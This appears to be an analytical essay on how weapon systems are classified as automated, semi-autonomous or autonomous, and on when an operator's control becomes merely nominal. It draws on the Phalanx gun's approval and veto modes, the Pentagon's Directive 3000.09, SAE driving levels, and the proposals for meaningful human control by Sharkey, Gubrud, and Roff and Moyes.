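# When an automated weapon becomes autonomous in practice because its operators cannot do their part

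## Automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces also own many weapons that come close to this but have a person either approve each shot or watch the weapon and stop it if necessary. Officials call these weapons automated, semi-autonomous or supervised. The labels matter because a government may review one class more strictly than another, and because they affect whom people blame when a weapon hits the wrong target.

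Critics argue that a weapon labelled automated or semi-autonomous can be autonomous in practice. If its operator has too many targets to judge, has stopped paying attention, trusts the machine too much to question it, or has lost the link to it, the machine is in effect picking the targets, whatever its manual calls it. This condition can be called effective autonomy, in which an operator is nominally in control but has no real influence on which targets the weapon engages. Whether the idea holds up depends a good deal on what "automated", "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" mean, and people use these words in several incompatible ways.

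### A gun with two modes

The Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has carried on its warships since about 1980, illustrates most of the distinctions. It is a last defence against anti-ship missiles, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre cannon with its own radars and computer. When the search radar picks up an object, the computer calculates its speed and course and uses preset limits to check whether it is approaching, moving as fast as a missile would, and on a path that will bring it near the ship. If it meets these criteria, a second radar tracks it and the mount swings the barrels towards it. While the gun fires, the radar follows both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer corrects the aim by the gap between them. All this has to happen fast because the gun is effective only over the last couple of kilometres, and a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre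 in about three seconds.

The crew can set the gun to either of two modes. In approval mode, which the literature on human factors calls management by consent, the machine does everything up to the shot. The console shows that a target meets the criteria, and the gun fires only if the operator presses a button. In veto mode, or management by exception, the gun fires as soon as a target meets the criteria, unless the operator presses a different button to hold fire. The barrels, radars, software and criteria are the same in both modes. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, which is important to much of the later argument because an overwhelmed or distracted operator is quite likely to do nothing.

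In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can work in veto mode. These weapons include the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defence systems, as well as devices that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. In all these cases, they wrote, the attack comes too quickly for a person to approve each engagement and still defend the ship or base. The weapons are designed this way because of that speed, which also limits what the person watching can do.

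### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion describes these arrangements by where a human stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, a person or machine selects it for attack, and the weapon attacks. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a statement to diplomats discussing limits on such weapons, gives the standard version. With a human "in the loop", the machine takes some action, then stops until a person takes a positive action. With a human "on the loop", the machine does not wait, but the person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

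A Phalanx thus has a human in the loop in approval mode and on the loop in veto mode. Scharre and Horowitz give the Israeli Harpy as an example of a weapon with no human in either place. It flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one. The person who launches it knows what kind of target it will hit but not which specific one.

Loops and modes match closely but not perfectly, because a person can be in the loop without an approval prompt. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on underwater microphones that steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Nobody could call it back, but the submarine's crew had found a particular ship and fired at it, so Scharre and Horowitz class the torpedo as a weapon with a human in the loop. Their criterion is that a person chose the target, and approving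 a machine's suggestion is one way of choosing.

An operator on the loop has less control than the phrase suggests. Scharre and Horowitz concede that in such short engagements the operator may be unable to prevent a wrong shot, and may only be able to stop the system from firing again. That is a real power, and a crew on the same ship can cut the electricity if the software does not respond, but it is much smaller than the power to decide whether a given aircraft gets hit. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a 2026 survey of the debate, the loop terms are not universally agreed legal classifications, and the actual degree of control depends partly on whether an operator can intervene before an engagement.

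### The Pentagon's definitions

The most detailed official definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. These definitions may change. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) noted that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given the department 90 days to update the Directive, and he feared that haste would weaken its safeguards. The wording below is from the January 2023 version.

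This text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, pointed out that the department had kept its 2012 definition almost unchanged. The department dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the edit seems to change little.

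An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a kind of autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition does not require the operator to be able to prevent every wrong engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, it may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to operators, rank those already selected, time the shot and home in on the target, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if crews use them in ways that make it likely the seeker will detect only the intended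 target when it switches on.

The glossary also clarifies what selecting involves by defining a "specific target group" as a discrete set of things, such as one flight of enemy aircraft or one formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count. This is why a Phalanx in veto mode is classed as autonomous. The crew has settled which type of object the gun may shoot at by accepting the limits on speed and course, but nobody has selected the particular object approaching. In approval mode, somebody selects it by pressing the button. The machine does all the searching, measuring and aiming in both modes, so the classification depends entirely on whether somebody presses the button.

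| Setting or weapon | What happens if the operator does nothing | Loop phrase | Directive's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, approval mode | No shot | In the loop | Semi-autonomous operation |
| Phalanx, veto mode | The gun fires | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy | It attacks a radar that fits | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The Phalanx has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and the Directive covers weapons as well as modes. For purposes of review, the department counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous, though it does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attack. A captain who leaves the gun in approval mode all month is therefore using an autonomous weapon system semi-autonomously. A weapon's class is separate from how a crew is using it on a given day, though the two are easy to confuse.

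The definitions also rest on different kinds of fact. "Can select and engage" describes what the weapon is able to do, while "intended to only engage" describes what somebody means it to do. The department classifies weapons by the operator's role, rather than by how clever the machine is, because its stated concern is human judgment over the use of force. But operators do not always perform the role intended for them.

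### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers often use "autonomous" differently, to describe how complicated a machine's behaviour is. Scharre and Horowitz, policy analysts who are reporting common usage rather than setting an engineering standard, describe a rough scale. On this scale, an automatic device, such as a toaster, a tripwire or a mine, gives a simple, mechanical response to its surroundings. An automated system, such as a programmable thermostat or a self-driving car, follows more complex rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, so that nobody can directly predict their behaviour by reading their code. An example is a robot that taught itself to walk.

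The Phalanx is automated on that scale because it applies fixed rules to radar measurements, but in veto mode it is autonomous under the Directive's definition. Both usages are correct, but people who don't notice the switch between them will misunderstand each other. A naval officer who calls the gun "merely automated" may be right about its software without answering someone who asks who picks the targets.

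The borders also stay in dispute because complexity increases without clear steps, so two informed people can disagree over whether the same system is automated or autonomous. Writers have tried to define "levels of autonomy", but their levels rarely match, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, dropped the idea.

The definition also matters politically because it decides what a ban would cover. In February, Scharre and Horowitz argued that any definition that included large numbers of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, because autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, did not yet exist. In April, the CNAS statement to diplomats said that at least 30 nations already had autonomous weapons "of a limited type", meaning supervised defences like Phalanx. The weapons had not changed in between. The difference was whether supervised weapons fully count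 as autonomous, as they do under the Directive.

By 2026 governments had narrowed some of their disagreement over definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the laws of war, uses a definition very close to the American one, and Outlook India reports that states agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, ahead of a treaty conference in November. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still complained that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, as should the drone that delivers the explosive.

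Even agreed definitions can be hard to apply. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then appears to have picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. If the target was the station, people selected it and the drone only homed in on it, but if the target was the tanks, the drone selected them. The American definitions would class the weapon differently in each case, and they give no obvious way to decide which case applies.

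### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz proposed to clear up much of this by dropping the single scale. They argued that "autonomy" refers to at least three different things, and that a machine can be high on one while low on another.

The first dimension of autonomy is the relationship between human and machine. The loop phrases describe this relationship, which depends on whether the machine waits for a person, acts under supervision, or acts with nobody able to step in. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from that of a toaster to that of a robot that learns. The third is the task the machine performs, which the CNAS statement calls the most important of the three. A toaster and a mine are about equally simple, and both run with no human in the loop once somebody has set them, but the mine's task is to kill people. On this view, it makes little sense to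 describe a whole machine as autonomous without specifying the task. A self-driving car may steer, brake and choose its own route while its passenger still chooses the destination.

The Phalanx shows that the dimensions can vary independently. Its complexity is modest, since it only compares measurements with limits. In approval mode, a person decides whether to fire at a particular incoming object. When an officer switches the gun to veto mode, the machine makes that decision under supervision, and the gun moves a long way up the first dimension although its software stays the same. The machine performs other tasks, such as searching and aiming, in both modes. Conversely, a very sophisticated program, able to recognise vehicles that no fixed rule could describe, might only make suggestions to an officer who decides on every one. It would be far more intelligent than the Phalanx but less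 autonomous in the decision to fire.

If anything could make an automated weapon autonomous in the sense that matters here, it would therefore be a change in the human role, not better software. An officer can make that change openly with a switch, and every definition above covers it. The case is harder when the human role changes without anyone touching the switch.

A version of the gun built with approval mode only would be semi-autonomous by the Directive's test. On most days, targets appear one at a time with long gaps between them, and the operator checks each against the ship's other radars and the known airline routes before pressing the button. During a raid, prompts arrive every second or two, and the operator has no time to check anything and presses the button each time it lights up. The gun is unchanged, but its operator can no longer do what the operator of a semi-autonomous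 weapon is assumed to do, which raises the question of whether the gun's class has changed.

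## Classifying a system by what its operator is expected to do

Whether an overwhelmed crew can make its gun autonomous depends on how autonomy is defined. Some definitions classify a weapon by its operator's role, so a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator is expected to select its targets. Others call a weapon autonomous only if it works out for itself what to do, and under these, nothing the crew does or fails to do can make a simple gun autonomous. Under a role-based definition, an overwhelmed crew might change the gun's class, depending on whether "role" means what the crew is supposed to do or what it actually does.

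### The operator's role as the test

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (March 2026), a short nonpartisan briefing for Congress on US policy, gives the plainest statement of the role-based view. It says the Pentagon's definitions are "principally grounded in the role of the human operator" in selecting and engaging targets, not in the weapon's sophistication. A less sophisticated weapon can therefore be classed as more autonomous. A "fire and forget" missile may carry a far more capable computer than the Phalanx, but it is semi-autonomous because a person identified its target, while the Phalanx in veto mode is autonomous.

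The primer is slightly looser than the Directive it summarises. It quotes the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon from "only engage" onwards and omits "intended to", so the definition describes what the weapon does rather than what someone intends it to do. The two are usually the same, but they differ when an operator stops selecting targets.

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts, where states debate autonomous weapons, has considered a similar idea. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes the group's discussion of "a technology-neutral approach", which would base the definition of autonomy on the human role in using a weapon instead of the weapon's technical characteristics.

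A definition based on the operator's role stays current when engineers change their techniques, as they do every few years, while one tied to a particular technique would go out of date. The question "who picks the target?" means the same thing for a gun from 1980 and for a neural network, and it is also the question that worries people. In his chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a volume he and Scharre edited for NATO in 2015, Williams works hard to separate "automatic" from "autonomous", then concedes that the difference is "almost irrelevant" to deciding how much human control is appropriate.

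Definitions based on sophistication can also be too narrow. According to *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service paper published in Eurasia Review, some countries count a weapon as autonomous only if it is capable of human-level cognition. A treaty with that definition would probably cover no weapon now in service.

The most practical reason to classify a system this way is that officials review it before anyone has used it in combat. The Congressional Research Service explains that senior Pentagon officials must approve certain weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Reviewers cannot yet observe what operators do in combat, so they have to go by what operators are supposed to do.

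Spazian and colleagues also repeat their institute's earlier finding that intelligent systems do not spontaneously become more autonomous, because people choose to give them more autonomy. That is surely right about software updates and mode switches. But anyone who believes in effective autonomy has to reject it as a general rule, since the concept implies that a machine can gain control over targeting without anyone choosing to give it that control.

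### Autonomy as a property of the machine

UNIDIR's earlier report, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), used a different test, taken from a 2015 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Under this test, an automated system follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation, while an autonomous system assesses its surroundings and selects actions based on what it finds, usually in pursuit of goals that somebody has set.

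By this criterion, the Phalanx is automated in both modes because it follows fixed rules. A drone ordered to find and follow a convoy is autonomous if it picks its own route, height and sensor as the weather and the convoy change, even if it carries no weapon. Some planning software that runs only on a server is also autonomous, and UNIDIR calls this autonomy "at rest".

Williams's chapter describes a scale built on the same principle by an industry group that advised NATO in 2004. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are a remotely controlled machine, an automated machine with fixed built-in reactions, an autonomous machine that pursues goals under fixed rules, and one that can rewrite some of its rules as it learns. The group placed nearly all the drones of the day on the two lower levels. A drone could move up this scale without any change in what its crew did.

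People who test weapons have good reason to prefer a machine-based definition. UNIDIR, writing about accidents, was concerned that machines might behave in unpredictable ways that their designers and operators could not easily prevent. A rule-bound gun can shoot down the wrong aircraft, but a tester can work out in advance which measurements will make it fire. That is much harder when the machine chooses among many actions, and giving a person a button does not make the software easier to predict. A machine-based classification also cannot be changed by an order, promise or press release.

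Some definitions explicitly separate a weapon's autonomy from its operator's role. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Tsagas, 2025) quotes Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who define such a weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, and can identify, select and attack a target without another agent's intervention. They add that it can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop. A weapon with these abilities would therefore be autonomous even if an officer approved every shot.

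The machine-based view relies on a distinction between following rules and choosing, which is hard to draw. All software follows rules, and "take the option with the highest score" is a rule for choosing. Williams considers the objection that an autonomous process might just be a very complicated automatic one, and answers that a truly self-governing machine must be able to learn and adapt. But this would exclude the non-learning planners that NATO's industry group put on its third level and called autonomous, so the machine-based tests classify a fairly ordinary kind of software differently.

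UNIDIR also took more than one view. On the same page as the Board's criterion, it aligned itself with a common definition of autonomous weapon systems that closely resembles the Directive's. Together, the two passages allow a weapon to be an autonomous weapon system without being an autonomous system, and the Phalanx in veto mode is arguably an example.

By the Board's criterion, overloading the operators of a gun like the Phalanx does not make it autonomous, because the gun is still bound by rules even when its supervisor is useless. Those who claim that overloaded operators make weapons autonomous must be using "autonomous" in the role-based sense.

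### Two guns, two sets of orders

Suppose an army issues identical sentry guns to two units. Each gun can either fire by itself or wait for an operator to press a button. One unit has orders to approve every shot, and the other has orders to let the gun fire and stop it if something goes wrong. The guns are in the same class under the machine-based view but in different classes under a strictly role-based view. If the units swapped guns, each gun's role-based class would change.

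Both answers have some merit. The guns are physically identical, and either could do what the other does as soon as an officer changed the orders. But if a person walked into range, a human would decide whether to fire at one post and the machine would decide at the other. The Directive counts any weapon with both modes as autonomous for purposes of review, so it classifies weapons less purely by the operator's role than the primer suggests.

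The Super aEgis 2, a South Korean gun turret, comes close to this case. According to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, it has numerous safety features against accidental firing, but the maker can modify most of them at a customer's request so that the software detects somebody and then controls the machine gun. Two customers could therefore own the same turret and expect quite different things of its operator.

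In a harder version of the case, neither gun has the switch and both need a button press for every shot, so both look semi-autonomous. One unit has orders to check each target against other information before pressing, while the other has orders to press whenever the light comes on. The Directive's 2012 text defined target selection as the determination that a particular target or group is to be engaged, and the second unit's operator makes no such determination. The commander who gave the order has accepted whatever type of object the gun flags, as a captain does by switching a Phalanx to veto mode. Going by the hardware alone, the required button press puts the second gun in a different class from the Phalanx, but it is hard to see why it should.

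### The sentry gun on the Korean border

We know the orders given to the two units. The SGR-A1, which the South Korean company Samsung Techwin built to guard the border with North Korea, is an example of a system whose orders outsiders don't know.

Saxon's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), reports that South Korea has deployed autonomous weapons on its border that can detect approaching soldiers and respond with lethal force. A Lawfare essay lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, the BBC and several other outlets among those who have described the SGR-A1 sentry robot as capable of firing autonomously. Its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied this. In 2007, according to *Popular Science*, the company said that a person must engage a key before hitting the "fire" button. In 2010 its spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire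 at detected foreign objects or figures".

The two denials differ slightly. "A person must engage a key" could describe a physical lock or a rule that soldiers follow, while "cannot" describes what the machine is able to do. If the gun has an automatic mode that the army forbids, the first denial could be true and the second false.

The sales material does not establish who decides to shoot. IFSEC Global's trade-press article *Samsung Techwin’s latest* quotes company literature that describes the closely related SGR-1 as a "remote controlled system". Samsung Techwin's product sheet, *Samsung SGR Series*, lists the weapon as an optional part and describes the surveillance in detail, including how one set of cameras tracks a target while another goes on searching.

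The company also had reasons to stress the human role. Stanford CIS's version of the essay, *The Foreign Policy Essay*, argues that neither Samsung Techwin nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous mode even if one existed, partly because the country had already had so much bad press about killer robots. That is a reason to discount the denials, but it isn't evidence that the mode exists.

If the software only applies fixed rules to camera images, the gun is automated under the Board's criterion whichever account is true, but this does not address the question in dispute. The role-based view does, but applying it requires knowing about the locks, the orders and what the soldiers do. For a secret weapon on a closed border, an outsider has to rely on what people with an interest in the answer say.

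The manufacturer of Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars, has described the operator's role in different ways. It told Saxon by email in 2015 that there was "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, and that the loitering mode did not exist in current systems. But in its promotional material, it said that Harpy operated autonomously, from detecting radars to destroying them.

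### Cars and the maker's intent

The best-known role-based classification is J3016, a standard for road vehicles from the engineering body SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes the principle as a division of responsibility between the human user and the driving system. According to *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), the levels mainly describe what the human in the driver's seat has to do.

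The levels that matter here are 2, 3 and 4. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3 the car also monitors the road, but a person must take over when it cannot continue. At Level 4 nobody in the car has to be ready to intervene, because when the car cannot continue it brings itself to safety, for instance by stopping on the shoulder. A Level 4 car can drive this way only in the conditions its designers have specified, while a Level 5 car would do so everywhere.

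A car may behave the same way on an ordinary stretch of road at all three of these levels, so section 8.2 of the standard sets the level by "production design intent", meaning what the maker intends the finished feature to do. A prototype of a driverless taxi is therefore still Level 4 when an employee is at the wheel. The rule is sensible in this case, because otherwise a company could turn any driverless prototype into a Level 2 car by putting an employee in it.

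But the rule gives the manufacturer considerable power. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the levels, points out that, in the standard's own words, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect intent as the manufacturer defines it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, showed what that could mean for the test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which the company was giving to selected customers.

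California's rules for autonomous vehicles applied to Levels 3 to 5, so a Level 2 label kept a car out of them. In November 2020, Tesla wrote to the state's regulators that its software continued to "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, a 2021 commentary in JURIST, quotes Tesla telling customers that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The commentary compares this description phrase by phrase with the SAE standard's definition of Level 4 and finds that it matches. It concludes that the software was Level 4, or at least Level 3, and that Tesla should not escape regulation through a label it had given itself.

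Their argument accepts design intent as the test and uses it against Tesla, but relying on intent is also its weak point. In its text, Tesla described what the cars would be able to do in future and added that unsupervised use would depend on much better reliability and on regulators' approval. The company could reply that it intended the current release for supervised driving and only a later one for unsupervised driving. As long as the class depends on intent, any maker can make this argument, and the maker holds most of the evidence. In a later article, Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, proposed rethinking the use of J3016 in law and distinguishing test platforms from production vehicles instead.

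The label affects drivers too. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the difference between supervised and driverless systems, and that drivers who overestimate the car's abilities may stop paying attention. If they do, the system is still classified as Level 2, but the driver isn't supervising it as Level 2 requires.

### Gubrud's objection to "semi-autonomous"

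Gubrud (2015), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had raised much the same objection to the Pentagon's Directive. A semi-autonomous weapon may do everything except select its targets, so the category depends on what "select" means, and he argued that the Directive barely explained it. Does a person select a target by name, by location, by physical description, or by type? If a weapon finds several matching ships and can hit only one, who selected the ship it hits?

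His main example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production. The manufacturer's video presented it as able to reroute around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among others nearby and plan its final approach, all without contact with a human decision maker. Gubrud asked officials in 2013 whether it was an autonomous weapon and got no answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, which at the time exempted it from the special review by senior officials. The Congressional Research Service now describes that review as applying to "covered" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the label may matter less now.

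Gubrud's deeper point was that even if an admiral has chosen a particular cruiser, the missile still has to determine whether the object it has detected is that cruiser or a passenger ship. Its computer has only radar returns and infrared images, which weather and countermeasures can degrade. The computer compares them with a database and produces a score, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. Nobody can set the threshold at certainty, because then the missile would never hit anything.

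Scharre and Horowitz replied that the definition should focus on the human's decision, and suggested rewording it to cover targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They didn't want to call what a weapon does a "decision", since that raises murky questions about machine intelligence. Gubrud answered that if a human nomination is enough, the robot assassin of the *Terminator* films might qualify as semi-autonomous, as long as a person gave it the name of its target.

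I think Gubrud has the better of this exchange on capability, though the reply has a point about responsibility.

 The admiral is answerable for choosing the cruiser either way, but that does not tell anyone how likely the missile is to hit it.

Gubrud's own proposal, "autonomy without mystery", drops intention from the definition. It counts a system as autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention, even if it does what its makers wanted, which shows only that it hasn't malfunctioned yet. Gubrud accepted that this makes many ordinary homing missiles autonomous. He preferred to list the older weapons a treaty should tolerate rather than define autonomy in a way that excludes them.

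Gubrud's test is stricter than the Directive's about missiles, but it does not classify a gun with an overwhelmed crew as autonomous. A gun that waits for a button press still needs human intervention to complete an engagement, even if the operator presses without thinking. Gubrud called such weapons "nearly autonomous" and wrote that control is not meaningful if operators just approve what the machine decides. He evidently saw the problem, but his definition does not address it, because it depends on whether the weapon needs a signal and not on whether anyone has thought before giving it.

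### Designed, ordered and performed roles

Much of the confusion comes from using "role" to mean three different things. The designed role is the one the maker built the system around, as reflected in the controls, software and manual. The ordered role is the one a commander gives the operator in a particular operation, through standing orders, rules of engagement or the choice of a mode. The performed role is what the operator actually does. The intended role, meaning what designers, doctrine or policy expect, covers the designed and ordered roles but not the performed one.

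| Situation | Designed role | Ordered role | Performed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-only gun, quiet day | Select each target | Check, then approve | Checks, then approves |
| Approval-only gun, orders to press at every light | Select each target | Press at every prompt | Presses at every prompt |
| Approval-only gun, mass raid | Select each target | Check, then approve | Presses at every prompt |
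| Level 4 prototype with a test driver | None | Watch and take over | Watches and takes over |
| Level 2 car, driver on the phone | Watch and take over | Watch and take over | None |

The test driver does more than the design calls for, but the car is still Level 4 under J3016. Likewise, the car whose driver is on the phone stays at Level 2, even though that driver does less than the design calls for. This consistency is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what kind of feature the car has than to a pedestrian.

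The role an operator actually performs can also shrink when nobody is lazy or breaks an order. Saxon interviewed a Dutch air force colonel about the F-35 fighter, which was then in development. In the older F-16, the pilot has to combine readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The F-35's computers would combine the readings and present the best information, which takes this judgment away from the pilot. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," the colonel said, but at least he would not have to spend time on it. Saxon concluded that it is artificial to class such an aircraft as either semi-autonomous or autonomous, because the pilot's actual role in targeting can vary so much. He is right that one label cannot describe every sortie, but his conclusion goes a little far, since a reviewer still has to classify the aircraft.

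The word "system" is also ambiguous. Williams points out that in military usage a system normally includes the crew, the control station and the communications links as well as the machine. The Predator system, for example, includes many people, although none of them are aboard the drone. If a weapon system includes its operators, a crew that stops checking targets has changed the system, even though the hardware is the same. If the term means only the hardware, the crew's conduct doesn't change the system. The Directive's phrase "without further intervention by an operator" fits the hardware reading more easily, because it treats the operator as someone who intervenes from outside.

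Classifying a system by its operator's intended role can still be reasonable. The Directive also tries to ensure that operators perform that role in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires adequate training, tests in realistic conditions and controls that trained operators can readily understand. These measures make operators more likely to perform their role, but cannot guarantee that they will.

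The review file lists the gun as semi-autonomous because the manual describes an operator who selects targets and the commander has ordered the crew to check each one. During the mass raid, nobody is selecting targets, so the label no longer describes how the gun is operating. Whether its class should then change is a separate question, taken up later. The raid differs from the quiet day in whether the operator had the time, information and ability to decide against pressing the button. A log of button presses would not show this difference, because it would record a press before every shot on both days.

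## What an operator needs in order to exercise control

An operator controls a weapon's choice of targets only if they could refuse a target that the machine has got wrong, and would do so. This takes at least six things:

- time to judge the target before the weapon fires
- information about the target that does not come from the machine's own conclusion
- attention to the task
- an understanding of what the machine does and how it tends to fail
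- authority to refuse
- a working means to intervene, such as a button whose signal reaches the weapon in time

An operator who entirely lacks any one of these has only a nominal role. This happened to the gun's operator in the mass raid, who had no time.

### Where the conditions come from

The list draws on two proposals about "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to have real, informed influence over a use of force. One is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats at the UN talks in Geneva. The paper starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

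The US government avoids the phrase "human control" in its own policy, but it accepts the second premise, that pressing a button is not enough. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to the UN expert group as saying that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". The delegation was defending automation, which it said could also put human judgment into effect. The US government and Moyes agree on this point despite disagreeing about a great deal else. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, an organisation that has called for human control over individual attacks.

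Roff and Moyes named four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. People should act in time and be able to intervene in time. Somebody should be accountable, including for failing to act.

These elements describe control by a whole organisation, from designers to courts, so some of them do little to give the operator at the console control. Roff and Moyes allowed "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and allowed another system to intervene. A circuit that shuts down a faulty gun within a millisecond is a good safety device, but it gives the operator no control over which target the gun engages. Accountability gives operators a reason to be careful, but even the threat of a court martial does not enable a crew to check a target in one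 second.

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, offered conditions that apply more directly to the operator. Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote that a commander or operator should:

1. have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning
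3. take an active mental part in the attack
4. have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the likely incidental harm
5. have a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack

Neither list explicitly requires that the operator's information be independent of the machine's, though awareness of the target area seems to depend on it. If the only evidence on the screen is a red symbol drawn by the computer, having more time to look at it won't help the operator judge whether the computer is right.

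The authority to refuse is also easy to overlook. An operator may have a refuse button but serve under a commander who punishes people for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with civilian systems, argues that where an organisation judges staff on how many cases they get through, overriding a machine should not harm their careers. The sentry-gun operator with orders to press at every light lacks this authority, even with unlimited time and an excellent camera.

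Some critics doubt that anyone can meet such conditions. An essay published by the ICRC (2018) cites people's cognitive limits when working with computers, the way algorithms reach conclusions, and the speed at which the machines act. These critics may well be right about some weapons. If so, the operators of those weapons do not control them, as people who worry about effective autonomy have been claiming.

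*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* makes a different complaint about meaningful human control: "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Breaking the concept into conditions helps somewhat, because an inspector can time an engagement or check whether there is a second sensor. But it does not establish how many seconds are enough, which Roff and Moyes expected to be a political choice.

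### Sharkey's five levels of control

Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016) proposed replacing the labels "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with levels of human supervision. His 2018 guidelines list the levels and assess each one.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
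| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Approval mode is level 3 and veto mode is level 4. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. He worries about level 2 for a similar reason. If the program ranks its list of targets, a hurried operator may just pick the first one.

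Sharkey's verdict on level 3 looks too sweeping. A level 3 operator with ten minutes, a separate camera and one proposed target could meet all five of Sharkey's own conditions, while a level 2 operator who must choose from a list of eighty targets in ten seconds meets hardly any of them. The levels describe how the designers have divided the work, so the conditions are still needed to judge whether the human can do their share.

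Level 4 is different because Sharkey put the shortage of time into its definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly modified his scale. In their level 4, the program selects and engages targets under a human who can override it and abort the attack, but they don't mention a time limit. A slow weapon that an operator could recall at any point in an hour would fit their level 4 but not really Sharkey's. Firlej and Taeihagh describe one weapon whose operator has no veto and another whose operator has a very short time to use one, and ask whether a human should count as controlling the second. They say the answer depends on the conditions in which the operator can actually override it.

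### What silence does

Suppose a ship's gun flags an object five kilometres away that is covering a kilometre every three seconds. The gun can hit it from two kilometres, so the operator has nine seconds before it comes within range. The object is a friendly jet with a broken identification transmitter, and another screen on the ship shows where it took off.

| What the operator does | Approval mode | Veto mode |
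|---|---|---|
| Looks elsewhere and does nothing | No shot | The gun fires at the jet |
| Checks and recognises the jet after six seconds | No shot | Presses hold-fire, so no shot |
| Checks but needs twelve seconds | No shot | The gun fires at the jet |
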